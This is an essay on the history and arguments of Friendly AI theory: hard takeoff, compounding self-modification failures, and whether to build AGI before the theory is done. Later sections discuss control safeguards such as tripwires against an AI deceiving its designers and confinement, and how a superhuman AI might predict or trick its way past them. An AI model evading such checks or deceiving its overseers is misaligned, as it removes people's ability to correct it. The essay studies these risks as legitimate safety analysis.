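# Time pressure and rigour in Friendly AI theory: should researchers finish the theory before anyone builds AGI?

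## What Friendly AI theory is and where the question came from

Friendly AI theory is the mathematics and philosophy that designers would need to specify a powerful AI that is good for humanity and stays that way, and to justify confidence in it before they run it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, named the subject around 2000 and wrote most of its early literature. From the beginning, people have worried that the theory may take decades and that a group that cares nothing for it may build such an AI sooner. So even people who agree that the theory would be worth having disagree about whether a careful group should wait for it.

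Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do most kinds of thinking that people can do. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all of them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the standard reason for thinking that the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He was in favour of starting it soon, and in a quotation collected by organism.earth he states flatly that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

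The faster the intelligence explosion, the less room there is for mistakes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) contrasted a slow takeoff, in which a machine needs months or years to pass the human level, with a hard takeoff, in which it reaches superintelligence in "weeks or hours". Engineers normally learn from failure, as when they study a bridge that sways and build the next one stiffer. After a hard takeoff, they would be unable to correct even the first serious error in the machine's goals. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm describe the danger as a self-improving AI whose goals differ from people's and which is too powerful for them to stop.

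Yudkowsky therefore argued that designers of Friendly AI had to "get it right the first time". He defended the assumption of a hard takeoff partly on engineering grounds. Planners of a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic when they estimate revenue, but ten times the expected traffic when they choose the steel. Designers of Friendly AI should likewise plan for the conditions that would test their design most severely. But he also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, which is a forecast as open to dispute as any other.

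### What the theory was meant to contain

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. This ruled out any safeguard that works only while the machine is weak or misinformed. He divided the work into content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how the AI learns this) and structure (what makes the AI want to learn it), and he held that only structure was a new kind of problem. He thought that listing prohibitions without addressing acquisition and structure was worse than useless. Programmers would almost certainly make errors, so they needed an architecture that could recover from them.

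Yudkowsky also expected the AI to rewrite itself, as a seed AI that starts below human level, improves its own code, and uses each improvement to make further ones. Whatever makes it friendly has to survive every rewrite. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) called this maintaining an invariant and thought it fairly straightforward in theory. He saw the hard part as finding an invariant that does what its designers think it does. If the goal were reward from a button that users press when the AI pleases them, a superintelligence might cover the solar system with computer memory to store ever larger reward totals. One trained to make people smile might make tiny smiley faces instead.

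A goal is no use without a procedure for acting on it, and that is what a decision theory supplies. The textbook rule gives each outcome *o* a number *U(o)*, its utility, and picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

In words, the agent adds up the value of every outcome, each weighted by its probability. Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World*, an early list of the field's open problems, includes two difficulties with this method. One arises when an agent considers changing its own decision mechanism. Yudkowsky had argued that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, causes problems for existing decision theories in this case. By this theorem, if a formal system T is strong enough for arithmetic and proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P.

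Suppose an AI approves a successor only after proving, in a formal system T, that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor also reasons in T, so the AI must prove, for each possible action, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, an AI that could prove this for every action could also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. If T is sound, the AI therefore can't prove it for every action. It can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, so its reasoning gets weaker with each rewrite.

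The other difficulty is what an agent should count as a consequence of its choice. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor that is almost never wrong has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, so it recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in the closed one. People who follow it tend to leave with a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the world, goes wrong in other cases. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory as a replacement, and Muehlhauser thought it appeared superior but still needed repair. An AI that can edit itself would presumably discard a decision rule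 that kept leading to worse outcomes for it, so its designers would want to know beforehand which rule it would keep.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should aim at coherent extrapolated volition. It should work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we would like to be, and act where those wishes agree. He gave the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B. Under the proposal, if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young Friendly AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

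Nobody knew how to compute such a thing. Muehlhauser wrote that philosophers had mostly shown which ways of extrapolating values fail, and that human choices do not fit a consistent utility function. Many of the problems on his list still lacked a precise mathematical statement, and finding one was part of the work. Some of this looks like serial research, meaning that its steps must be done in order, so adding researchers does little to speed it up. For example, it is hard to prove that a goal survives self-modification before defining what kind of object the goal is.

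### The early case for haste

Yudkowsky at first favoured speed over patience. In the late 1990s he came to expect that molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, would yield weapons able to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence built before then. In a message from March 1999, preserved in a reply by den Otter (1999) in the mailing-list thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015 and thought 2020 was a realistic date for a self-improving AI. On his most optimistic schedule, his own AI project would succeed in 2006, three years after the earliest date he gave for the war.

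Some people on the list preferred to wait for uploading, the transfer of human minds into computers. Yudkowsky (1999), in the thread *IA vs. AI*, answered in July that uploading would not reach the average person until 2060, and that they would have to hold off a nanotechnological war for 45 years.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed speeding up AI so that it would not arrive too late. He set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI, though he preferred 2005. He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 at the then-current pace, while the even-odds date for nanotechnology had moved from 2012 to 2010 or earlier. He thought investment could accelerate AI relatively easily, but not uploading. He did not expect deterrence to hold, because nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limits that make nuclear war unlikely. He again reasoned by expected value, comparing how far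 each available action shifts the probabilities of the possible futures and how much those futures differ in worth.

Yudkowsky (1999), replying to den Otter, concluded that people had the best chance of getting what they wanted if they created an AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. Billy Brown (1999), in the same thread, quotes Yudkowsky calling humanity's treatment by superintelligent "Powers" a "fifty-fifty coinflip". Yudkowsky added that he just didn't know, and that this chance was still ten times larger than the chances of all the other happy outcomes put together.

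Others objected at once. Den Otter thought that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated superintelligence, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay superintelligence until he could become superintelligent himself. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without an early AI. Events so far fit Brown's guess better than Yudkowsky's forecast, since 2015 passed without nanotechnological weapons or a war fought with them. Yudkowsky later conceded in *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that he had planned to pursue AI at full speed before he ever worried about nanotechnology, and that the worry only gave him a different reason to do so.

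The argument can still be made without its original premise about nanoweapons, though. If the threat is instead a careless AI project, the argument becomes that a careful group should launch an imperfect system because something worse will otherwise come first. This version has the same weakness, because the group must guess when a rival will launch and how likely its own system is to succeed, then do something irreversible based on both guesses.

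### An institute for the theory

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, intending to build a Friendly AI themselves. Its first stated mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

*Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published the following June, still put AI ahead of nanotechnology, arguing that success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than the reverse. It also explained that there is a deadline because, at some unknown date, a less careful project would launch a system that nobody can recall. Faster computers make AI easier to build, because brute force can replace insight, but Yudkowsky saw no obvious way in which they make it easier to build a Friendly AI, which depends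 on understanding. Better hardware therefore lowers the skill that a careless builder needs without making the careful builder's problem any easier. Yudkowsky thought that if computing became so abundant that blind search could produce an AI, humanity might survive a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

Short of that point, he was fairly relaxed. He predicted that programming the Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many hours as the rest of the AI, so skipping it would save a project little time. His estimate did not include the years that the theory itself might need.

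In 2001, although Yudkowsky wanted the theory more than anyone, he recommended a partial safeguard for projects that lacked it. A self-improving program would count its own improvements. If it usually made 1,000 a day and the count reached 50,000 without a programmer's approval, the program would stop improving itself and page the programmers. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. He judged that a simple counter would provide 90 per cent of the possible function for 10 per cent of the effort, and he wanted one in every self-improving system, whatever its makers thought they were building.

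Yudkowsky abandoned the case for haste in late 2002, a change of mind he describes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (also on Read the Sequences). The institute then moved in stages from trying to build AI to working on theory. Its 2010 mission statement included developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. In 2013, according to Timelines, it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cut back its public outreach and turned its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Almost no one else was working in the field. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker for the institute says it turned to technical work partly because it needed to make progress "since no one else will".

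MIRI (2014) presented the stakes as the whole future course of humanity, because future people vastly outnumber those alive now. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) concedes that few people expected a non-profit research group to be the first to build AI. It also warns that the world's elites might ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away. It would then be especially difficult to develop the mathematics in time, and humanity would have to gamble on powerful AIs "we have little reason to trust".

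### The question in 2026

Large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now build AI by training neural networks, and they release stronger systems every few months. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a network until it predicts text well. Further training reinforces answers and actions that people, other AI systems or automatic checks rate highly. Engineers do not write the resulting goals themselves, and no one can prove that those goals would survive if the system redesigned itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky advised designers to plan for a machine whose thinking they could not read and which could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried. Today's networks are much closer to that machine than to the transparent goal systems he hoped to design.

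Researchers now call the problem alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers or humanity intend. They test models, monitor them and study their inner workings. Many large developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model poses one. This work yields evidence about how a system behaves and, increasingly, why, but not the justification in advance that Friendly AI theory was supposed to provide. MIRI, which set out to provide that justification, has since shifted its main effort to policy.

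In today's terms, the question is whether developers who take the danger seriously should wait to build AGI until they have such a theory, even though less careful developers may not. The theory-first position is that no one should build AGI until a theory gives positive reason to expect it to be safe. The best-effort position is that a careful project should launch with the best safety it has if a worse project would otherwise be first. The build-and-learn position is that a useful theory of safety can only come from experiments on early AI systems. The slowdown position is that researchers should be given more time by delaying AGI through agreement, law or restraint.

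## The case for finishing the theory first

Yudkowsky's case for waiting began with his own mistake. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes working out in late 2002 what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done if anyone had built them. He concluded that they would have been fatal, as far as they were coherent enough to do anything.

When he argued for haste, he claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental error, but he later thought this risk had never seemed real to him. He had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he assumed that if people lived to create a superintelligence, it would be too smart to turn out badly. Even after he began writing about Friendly AI, he was like a teenager who knows that car crashes happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

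### Pass or fail

Yudkowsky wrote that he finally understood he "was not being graded on a curve". When a teacher grades on a curve, the best student gets the top mark even if the whole class did badly. But the most careful of ten AI projects can still build a system that kills everyone.

Suppose a careful project's system has a one-in-a-million chance of turning out well, and a careless rival's has one in ten million. The careful project's system is ten times as likely to turn out well, but launching it first improves humanity's chances by less than one in a million. If the chances were 30 per cent and 10 per cent, launching first would gain 20 percentage points, and the case for racing would be strong. So the pass-or-fail argument rests on the factual claim that every project without the theory has a chance so close to zero that the differences hardly matter.

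Yudkowsky compared building AGI without the theory to stepping on ground that may hold a landmine, where you can have excellent reasons for taking the step and still be blown up. He decided that the only rule that could have saved him was to refuse to go on until he positively knew the ground was safe. People who wanted to press ahead often told him that he couldn't know their designs would fail, which he thought was like asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. In his view, so few possible designs are good for people that a builder who merely can't rule out success should expect to fail.

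The minefield comparison leaves out the rival. Standing still usually keeps a person in a minefield safe, but the members of a careful project that stops may still be killed by a rival's step. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that the rival makes the situation worse without making the ground any safer, but that doesn't help a project that has good reason to think its own next step is less dangerous than its rival's.

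He also suggested why builders find the race so persuasive. AI researchers can easily picture a headline about someone else solving the problem first, and founders know that they can run out of money, but he suspected that killing six billion people by their own mistake was much less real to them. He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and his main evidence was that he used to talk the same way. In a comment on the essay on the online forum LessWrong, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman put the point more carefully. He wrote that the argument for cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival "is not wrong", but goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. I find Shulman's version easier to defend, since a builder's motives are a reason to check his estimates but don't by themselves make them false.

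Status pushes builders in the same direction. Yudkowsky wrote that a researcher who says "I'm not ready to write code" immediately loses standing. He thought this happened because the field had no recognised place for people who intended to build AGI, knew they couldn't yet, and were working on what they lacked. Ben Goertzel, who was developing his own AGI system, replied that this was simply theoretical AI research and that plenty of academics did it. Yudkowsky answered that those academics no longer expected their work to end in building an AGI.

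Shane Legg, an AI researcher who expected the first powerful AGI to arrive before the theory was finished, pressed Yudkowsky on the deadline. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a sheer blank wall, whose height doesn't depend on how much time anyone has. He thought that researchers who watch their rivals and the clock will in practice fail to see what the problem demands. This is sensible advice about how to do research, but a project could follow it and still have to decide one day whether to launch. Tim Tyler, another commenter, doubted that outcomes divide cleanly into passes and fails, and he noted that people who believe they do might be tempted to gamble on passing. Testing the pass-or-fail view would take later evidence from real AI systems.

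Yudkowsky had some hope of finishing in time. He argued, generalising by his own account from one data point, that anyone able to build AGI would come to understand the danger and stop, as he had. He expected the people who carried on to mostly lose years to vague and wasteful methods. This hope now looks misplaced. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who debated Yudkowsky in 2013 and now runs Anthropic, both heard the argument from Yudkowsky himself and still went on to lead work on some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

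### How small chances of failure add up

The pass-or-fail argument depends on a project without the theory having almost no chance of success. Yudkowsky gave a reason to think so in January 2013. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala had criticised what they took to be the plan of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which was to develop a perfect theory and then build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. They wanted the institute to also put some effort into imperfect safeguards for imperfect systems.

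Yudkowsky replied that nobody at the institute was pursuing perfection for its own sake. He was worried about an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. Suppose that each rewrite has a small chance *p* of warping the AI's goals, and that this chance is the same however well the earlier rewrites went. The chance of getting through *n* rewrites is then:

P(no failure) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The approximation is good when *p* is small. For a billion rewrites it gives:

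| Chance of failure per rewrite | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 5 × 10^−435 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | about 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | about 99% |

A failure rate of one in a million, though excellent for most machines, would make survival practically impossible here. Ordinary testing is little help at the rates required, because engineers who see no failures in *N* independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. They would need about 300 billion flawless trials to establish a rate below 1 in 100 billion.

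Yudkowsky proposed to stop the failures from being independent. A computer chip behaves almost deterministically, so designers might be able to prove that every rewrite the AI approves will preserve its goals. In the October 2013 discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he explained that such proofs would cover the AI's reasoning but not the outside world, about which it would remain uncertain. The core that approves rewrites would work the same way every time. If the designers had a 10 per cent chance of getting that core wrong, and it otherwise never failed, the AI would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the same as its chance of surviving one. Löb's theorem matters because it is an obstacle to this kind of proof.

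The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose you don't know whether a design has a flaw, so you give it a 50 per cent chance of never failing and a 50 per cent chance of failing twice in every million rewrites. The average is still one failure per million, as in the first row of the table, but the chance of surviving a billion rewrites is now about 50 per cent. A commenter under Sotala and Fox's post made a similar objection. A flaw in how an AI rewrites itself either exists or doesn't, so several clean rewrites are evidence against a large flaw, though they reveal little about a rare one. You therefore can't conclude from the arithmetic that a particular design is doomed, only that its designers can't know whether it is unless they can rule out a small, persistent failure rate.

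The failure rate might also fall as the AI gets better at checking its own work. If the first rewrite has a 1 in 100 chance of failure, the second 1 in 1,000, and so on, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many rewrites follow. In general, the AI has some chance of never failing if the risks add up to a finite total and no single rewrite is certain to fail. But this helps only if the AI uses its growing ability to protect its original goals. If an early rewrite has already distorted those goals, better checking will preserve the distorted version.

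Another commenter objected that nobody can assume a bug will survive a billion rewrites without anyone finding and fixing it. The reply was that a bug in the part of the AI that chooses its rewrites may stop it from recognising the bug. Yudkowsky gave a deeper reason in the conversation published by Open Philanthropy, which is that "reality doesn't bite back" when an AI's values change. An AI that believes things fall upward will soon make bad predictions, which the parts that still work can use to detect the error. But if something changes a tenth of its values, the other nine tenths have no failed prediction from which to detect the change.

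If a system could repair its values, occasional errors would be tolerable. Suppose we could measure how sound an AI's goals are, from 1 for perfect to 0 for an irreversible catastrophe, and that each rewrite may raise or lower the score but never lowers it on average. An AI that starts at 0.95 will then have an expected score of at least 0.95 after any number of rewrites. Since no score can exceed 1, it must have at least a 95 per cent chance of never reaching zero. An AI could therefore conceivably avoid compounding failure without proof. But nobody has such a measure, and finding one would be a large part of the theory.

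### Why Friendliness shapes the whole design

Yudkowsky told Legg that anyone who hopes to build the AGI first and add safety afterwards misunderstands the problem, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He regarded Friendly AI research as AGI research that rules out most possible designs because they are unstable. In the 2013 conversation, he guessed that only a tenth of the work would be specifying how the AI should arrive at its values, and the rest would be building the remainder of the AI so that this specification kept working as the system improved itself.

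Muehlhauser offered autopilot software as an imperfect comparison. Engineers who need guarantees about how a system behaves choose a very different architecture from engineers who just want something that works. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be a huge patchwork of machine-learning methods, which nobody designing for safety from the start would build. In his reply to Sotala and Fox, Yudkowsky wrote that adding Friendliness to an AI not designed for it would be like making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm.

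Yudkowsky didn't think every part of a Friendly AI needed the same rigour. When Amodei asked whether one could include a vision system based on neural networks, he was basically happy with this, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the system made no decisions about what to do. He also didn't care where a proof came from if the AI could check it, unless the source was a hostile superintelligence able to break out. He was nervous about systems that choose a policy (a rule for acting) because it worked the last thousand times. He thought that if such a policy also controlled how the AI rewrote itself, even another 50 years of research might not make it usable.

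Yudkowsky worried about what he called context change. He trusted a statistical guarantee as long as the next trial resembled the earlier ones. A superintelligence would have options that no earlier version had, so its behaviour in tests might be a poor guide to what it would do. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, objected that the world changes all the time, and that an AI too brittle to cope with this would never become capable enough to be dangerous. Amodei similarly thought that many potentially world-ending AIs would first fail in some more ordinary way. Yudkowsky answered that he feared the programmers would misunderstand the AI, not that the AI would misunderstand the world. It could know perfectly well what they wanted and pursue something else.

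Steinhardt also objected that safety lies on a sliding scale. He argued that the more technical safety research people have done, the later in development they can add its results. Builders who start with safety need the least technical work, but someone has to persuade them to start that way. This seems a fair correction to the strict version of Yudkowsky's claim, which implies that later safety work is nearly worthless. But today's leading systems get their goals from training, which puts them among the kinds of systems that troubled Yudkowsky.

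### What "provably safe" means

In a reply to Samantha Atkins, a commenter on the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky said he wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness means at the root of the system, and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI has this property when it starts, assuming that the chips work as they should. He also wanted a formal account of how the AI reasons about itself, including the condition that it will try to prove before each rewrite of itself. Critics often take the theory-first position to be a demand for certainty. Atkins had asked whether he really believed that a human could ever be 100 per cent sure of an AGI design, and he answered that he wasn't asking for a probability of 1.

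Such a proof could still be wrong, or it could be a valid proof of the wrong property. A cryptography research assistant who backed Yudkowsky in the 2013 discussion recalled a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Yudkowsky also distinguished precision from formality, because researchers can label parts of a system they don't understand and then write logical formulas about the labels. He thought they should first work out which parts those are, and then how to look inside them.

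The high standard was partly a way of finding mistakes. Yudkowsky thought that someone content with a 40 per cent chance of success would never examine the problem closely enough to learn that the real chance was about zero. He had seen many proposals for quick safeguards and believed that none would work. He allowed that the problem might turn out to be easier than he expected, but said he was insisting on certain steps because he hadn't yet thought of a way to do without them.

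Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's essays, gave the clearest account of what the standard permits in a reply to Legg on LessWrong. He wrote that a plan known to have even a 1 per cent chance of success already counts as a Friendly AI design, though perhaps a poor one. If doom were otherwise 99.9 per cent likely, he thought people should use the plan, because it would raise their chance of survival from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. On this account, the theory-first position has an exception for emergencies, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone without the theory can know that a plan has that 1 per cent chance.

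Nesov used "know" to mean more than a feeling that the plan might work. He compared a project that tries to improve an AGI's safety at the last minute to someone who has found 100 bits of a 150-bit key. About a quadrillion possible keys remain. Finding ten more bits makes a correct guess roughly a thousand times more likely, but still leaves about a trillion possibilities. The extra work is almost worthless for a single guess. But a computer that could keep guessing would get through a trillion keys fairly quickly, so the comparison works only if the builders get one attempt.

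Nesov thought that people who understood the problem well enough to calculate that a design had a 1 per cent chance of success would probably understand it well enough to find one they were more than 99 per cent sure of, before allowing for surprises. Yudkowsky similarly thought that anyone who could honestly guarantee 90 per cent could reach 99.99999 per cent with some extra effort, and he doubted that statistical testing could reach even 90. Both expected most designs to have either almost no chance or near certainty of success, but neither gave much evidence for this. If many designs have a 20 or 40 per cent chance, and builders can recognise them, Nesov's exception would let a careful project launch one when the alternative was almost certain doom.

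Yudkowsky accepted safeguards on top of the theory, such as a tripwire that detects an AI beginning to look for ways to deceive its designers. But he wanted the designers to abandon their whole approach if the tripwire went off. He thought that fixing the immediate problem and declaring the AI back on track would be suicide.

### How much depends on a hard takeoff

Sotala replied to Yudkowsky's arithmetic that he and Fox had already accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion in the case of a hard takeoff. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a hard takeoff would soon follow the first AGI. If it didn't, some people might keep powerful but limited systems in check while others finished a system that deserved trust.

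Speed matters because it determines how often people can check the AI. An AI that rewrites itself every millisecond completes a billion rewrites in less than 12 days. At one rewrite a second, the same number takes almost 32 years. Suppose that inspectors have time to look for warped goals and restore an earlier version whenever they find them. At one failure per million rewrites, a billion rewrites will produce about 1,000 failures. If inspectors independently catch each one 99 per cent of the time, they will still miss about ten, and the chance that they catch every one is about 1 in 22,000. For a 90 per cent chance of catching them all, they would have to miss no more than about 1 in 10,000. A slow takeoff therefore makes survival possible at failure rates that would otherwise be hopeless, but only if inspection is very reliable. Builders could also lower the risk by making far fewer rewrites.

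The pass-or-fail argument also depends on takeoff speed, because people can learn from a failure they survive. In the conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky conceded that he would be much more optimistic about civilisation's ability to respond if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat larger than the last. AI has so far advanced through years of successive releases, which has given people more chances to learn than his hard takeoff scenario would have. That history doesn't rule out a sudden jump once AI systems do most of the research.

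The landmine rule applies to any irreversible step, whether the harm takes hours or decades. Shulman's warning about biased use of the race argument doesn't depend on any assumption about takeoff. The claim about design depends partly on takeoff speed. Reality doesn't correct an AI's values at any speed, but a slow takeoff would give builders time to discard a bad architecture and start again.

One participant in the 2013 discussion thought the theory would be needed even in a very slow takeoff. He argued that people can't debug an AI if they don't know accurately what they want it to do, and that unfriendly systems could end up in control even if they grew gradually. Fox and Sotala's side agreed that the theory was the most important work and wanted stopgaps alongside it. Early systems might serve as test beds or even help with the research. But however gradual the approach, people will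 at some point run the first system that they could not stop if it turned against them. How much they can learn about that system from earlier ones depends on how similar they are.

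## The case for launching with the best safety available

The best-effort position holds that if a careless rival is about to launch, a project should launch first, even if it wants the theory as badly as Yudkowsky did. Shane Legg argued for something close to this in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, in comments on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He thought that people who looked for this solution without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the search to take longer than somebody else would need to build an AGI, because Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many and had chosen a harder version of the problem while allowing itself fewer methods. A design that is provably safe on paper is no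 use if another group's AGI has already killed everyone. Legg therefore wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter.

Both objections have held up fairly well. Early Friendly AI theory was largely about a machine that edits its own code to pursue an explicit goal. Companies don't build AI that way now, and the theory is still unfinished.

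Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome. Beating a rival helps only if your system would be better than the rival's. A project that means to launch only a system it knows to be friendly can't finish faster by leaving out the friendliness, because it would no longer be building that system.

Legg thought it might not be very hard to do better than rivals on safety, because most AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about it was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety. Nesov had warned that nature doesn't care whether you did your best. Legg answered that "if somebody else launches the first AGI, it kills you just the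 same", however committed you are to Friendly AI theory.

Legg then asked Nesov for a concrete case in which it would be wrong to make the first AGI as safe as possible. Nesov didn't give one. He was happy for a team to take an existing AGI design, halt its launch and work out how to make it friendly, though he pointed out that such a project would have left the race. He objected to last-minute improvements made without a workable plan, because he thought safety was such a small target that a near miss was as bad as a wide one. He and Legg agreed that it matters whose system is safer, but they disagreed about whether a moderate effort makes any system safer.

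### A small chance of full safety or a larger chance of partial safety

In 2013, Joshua Fox and Sotala put numbers on Legg's side of the argument. They preferred a 40 per cent chance of achieving safeguards that are 40 per cent safe to a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying the figures gives each plan's overall chance of a good outcome:

| Plan | Chance of achieving it | Safety if achieved | Chance of a good outcome |
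|---|---|---|---|
| Complete theory | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Imperfect safeguards | 40% | 40% | 0.16 |

The imperfect plan's chance of success is six percentage points higher. If *s* is the probability that its safeguards work, the two plans break even when 0.40 × *s* = 0.10, which makes *s* 25 per cent. The figures were only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that failing to achieve either plan means certain disaster.

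The theory is unlikely to be finished in time, partly because teams are racing to build AGI. Fox and Sotala expected that a team free to use any trick that worked would beat one that had to prove its design safe. They cited OpenCog, which Goertzel was building, as an example of the big, messy designs that would probably arrive first.

They also doubted that any theory could deliver 100 per cent. Even if the proofs were right, a working system would have to stray from the mathematics. They pointed to AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent, from which researchers had so far built only toy programs. An AGI built from a finished theory would therefore need the same sort of safeguards as one built without it. This is a reason to work on safeguards even if the 40 per cent figures are far too optimistic.

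Yudkowsky disputed the claim that the safeguards would be 40 per cent safe. He put the chance of safety at about zero, because failures compound and a designer content with 40 per cent won't look hard enough to find the flaw. He advised anyone who wanted to add safety to an existing AI to pick one subproblem and ask how they could solve it and know they had solved it. He suspected they would soon give up on add-on safety, because it would look harder than building the AI.

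This is a good reason to distrust the 40 per cent, but it doesn't show that the right figure is zero. Yudkowsky's zero was also a personal judgement, and one commenter asked whether he had published the analysis behind it. Fox and Sotala had already argued that when somebody feels 99 per cent sure by intuition, the real figure is more like 70. If imperfect safeguards have a 1 per cent chance of working, the plan's overall chance falls to 0.004. At 30 per cent it is 0.12, still slightly better than the theory. If you accept the 40 per cent but allow some chance that Yudkowsky is right and the true figure is zero, the theory becomes the better bet once that chance exceeds 37.5 per cent.

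All this assumes that people must choose one plan. Fox and Sotala actually recommended working on both in parallel, which makes the case for safeguards much easier. Suppose that work on safeguards takes enough talent away from the theory to cut its chance from 10 to 9 per cent, and that builders fall back on the safeguards only if the theory isn't ready. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance of a good outcome is:

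0.09 + 0.91 × 0.40 × 0.40 ≈ 0.24

The safeguards need to be only about 3 per cent safe, instead of 25, to make up for the lost percentage point. To reject them, you would have to be more than 93 per cent sure that Yudkowsky was right to think the effort wasted. This assumes that builders will use the safeguards only as a fallback, which is doubtful because people who half trust a safeguard may launch before they need to.

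Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, made a simpler argument the same year. He granted that Friendly AI was extremely hard and that a non-profit would probably not build it in time, but argued that an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would still be better than one with 40. His opponent in the debate said this wasn't clear, because an AI that almost shares human values might do worse things than one that is indifferent to them. Setting that possibility aside, Muehlhauser's argument assumes much less than Fox and Sotala's, because it requires only that more effort helps somewhat, not that anyone can say how much.

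Muehlhauser's answers under Sotala's post were also close to Legg's view. He wrote that the institute's AGI design would probably not be ahead of others, and that the institute should build strong relationships with the top AGI researchers and share its work on Friendliness with them. This would make the first AGI safer whoever built it. But insights into safe AGI may also help careless builders, and Muehlhauser said he was about to meet Yudkowsky and a few others to decide whether to publish one piece of research.

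### When layers of safety fail together

Another commenter on the post asked what the backup plan was if a proof of friendliness turned out to be wrong. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and researcher, gave the standard answer from computer security, which is to have "many levels of security" so that one error doesn't bring down the whole system. He suggested confining the AI and setting triggers that would reveal problems with its goals. Designers might also make the AI cautious enough to leave the Earth alone, which would limit the damage from a mistake. Somebody objected that an AI indifferent to the Earth would destroy it as a side effect of its other activities. Gwern's point was that the layers together would still be better than any one alone, even if each could have flaws like this.

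Yudkowsky thought it was stupid for a person to try to outwit a hostile superhuman mind over a text channel. He took triggers more seriously, but thought that an AI that rewrites itself will keep a trigger only if its goals favour letting people stop and examine it. Writing such goals was a hard open problem, so these safeguards depend partly on the theory they are supposed to back up.

Another commenter expected a superhuman AI to predict the triggers, or to trick its keepers into revealing them. Gwern replied that extra layers help unless they all fail in exactly the same cases. The commenter called this "perfect correlation" "a virtual certainty", because the AI would find a single weakness that no human had imagined. Gwern said the commenter was ascribing "magical powers" to the AI, and left the discussion.

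A simple model separates what each of them got right. Suppose that there is a probability *c* of a common weakness that defeats every safeguard at once. Otherwise, each of *n* safeguards fails independently with probability *p*. Then:

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × p^n

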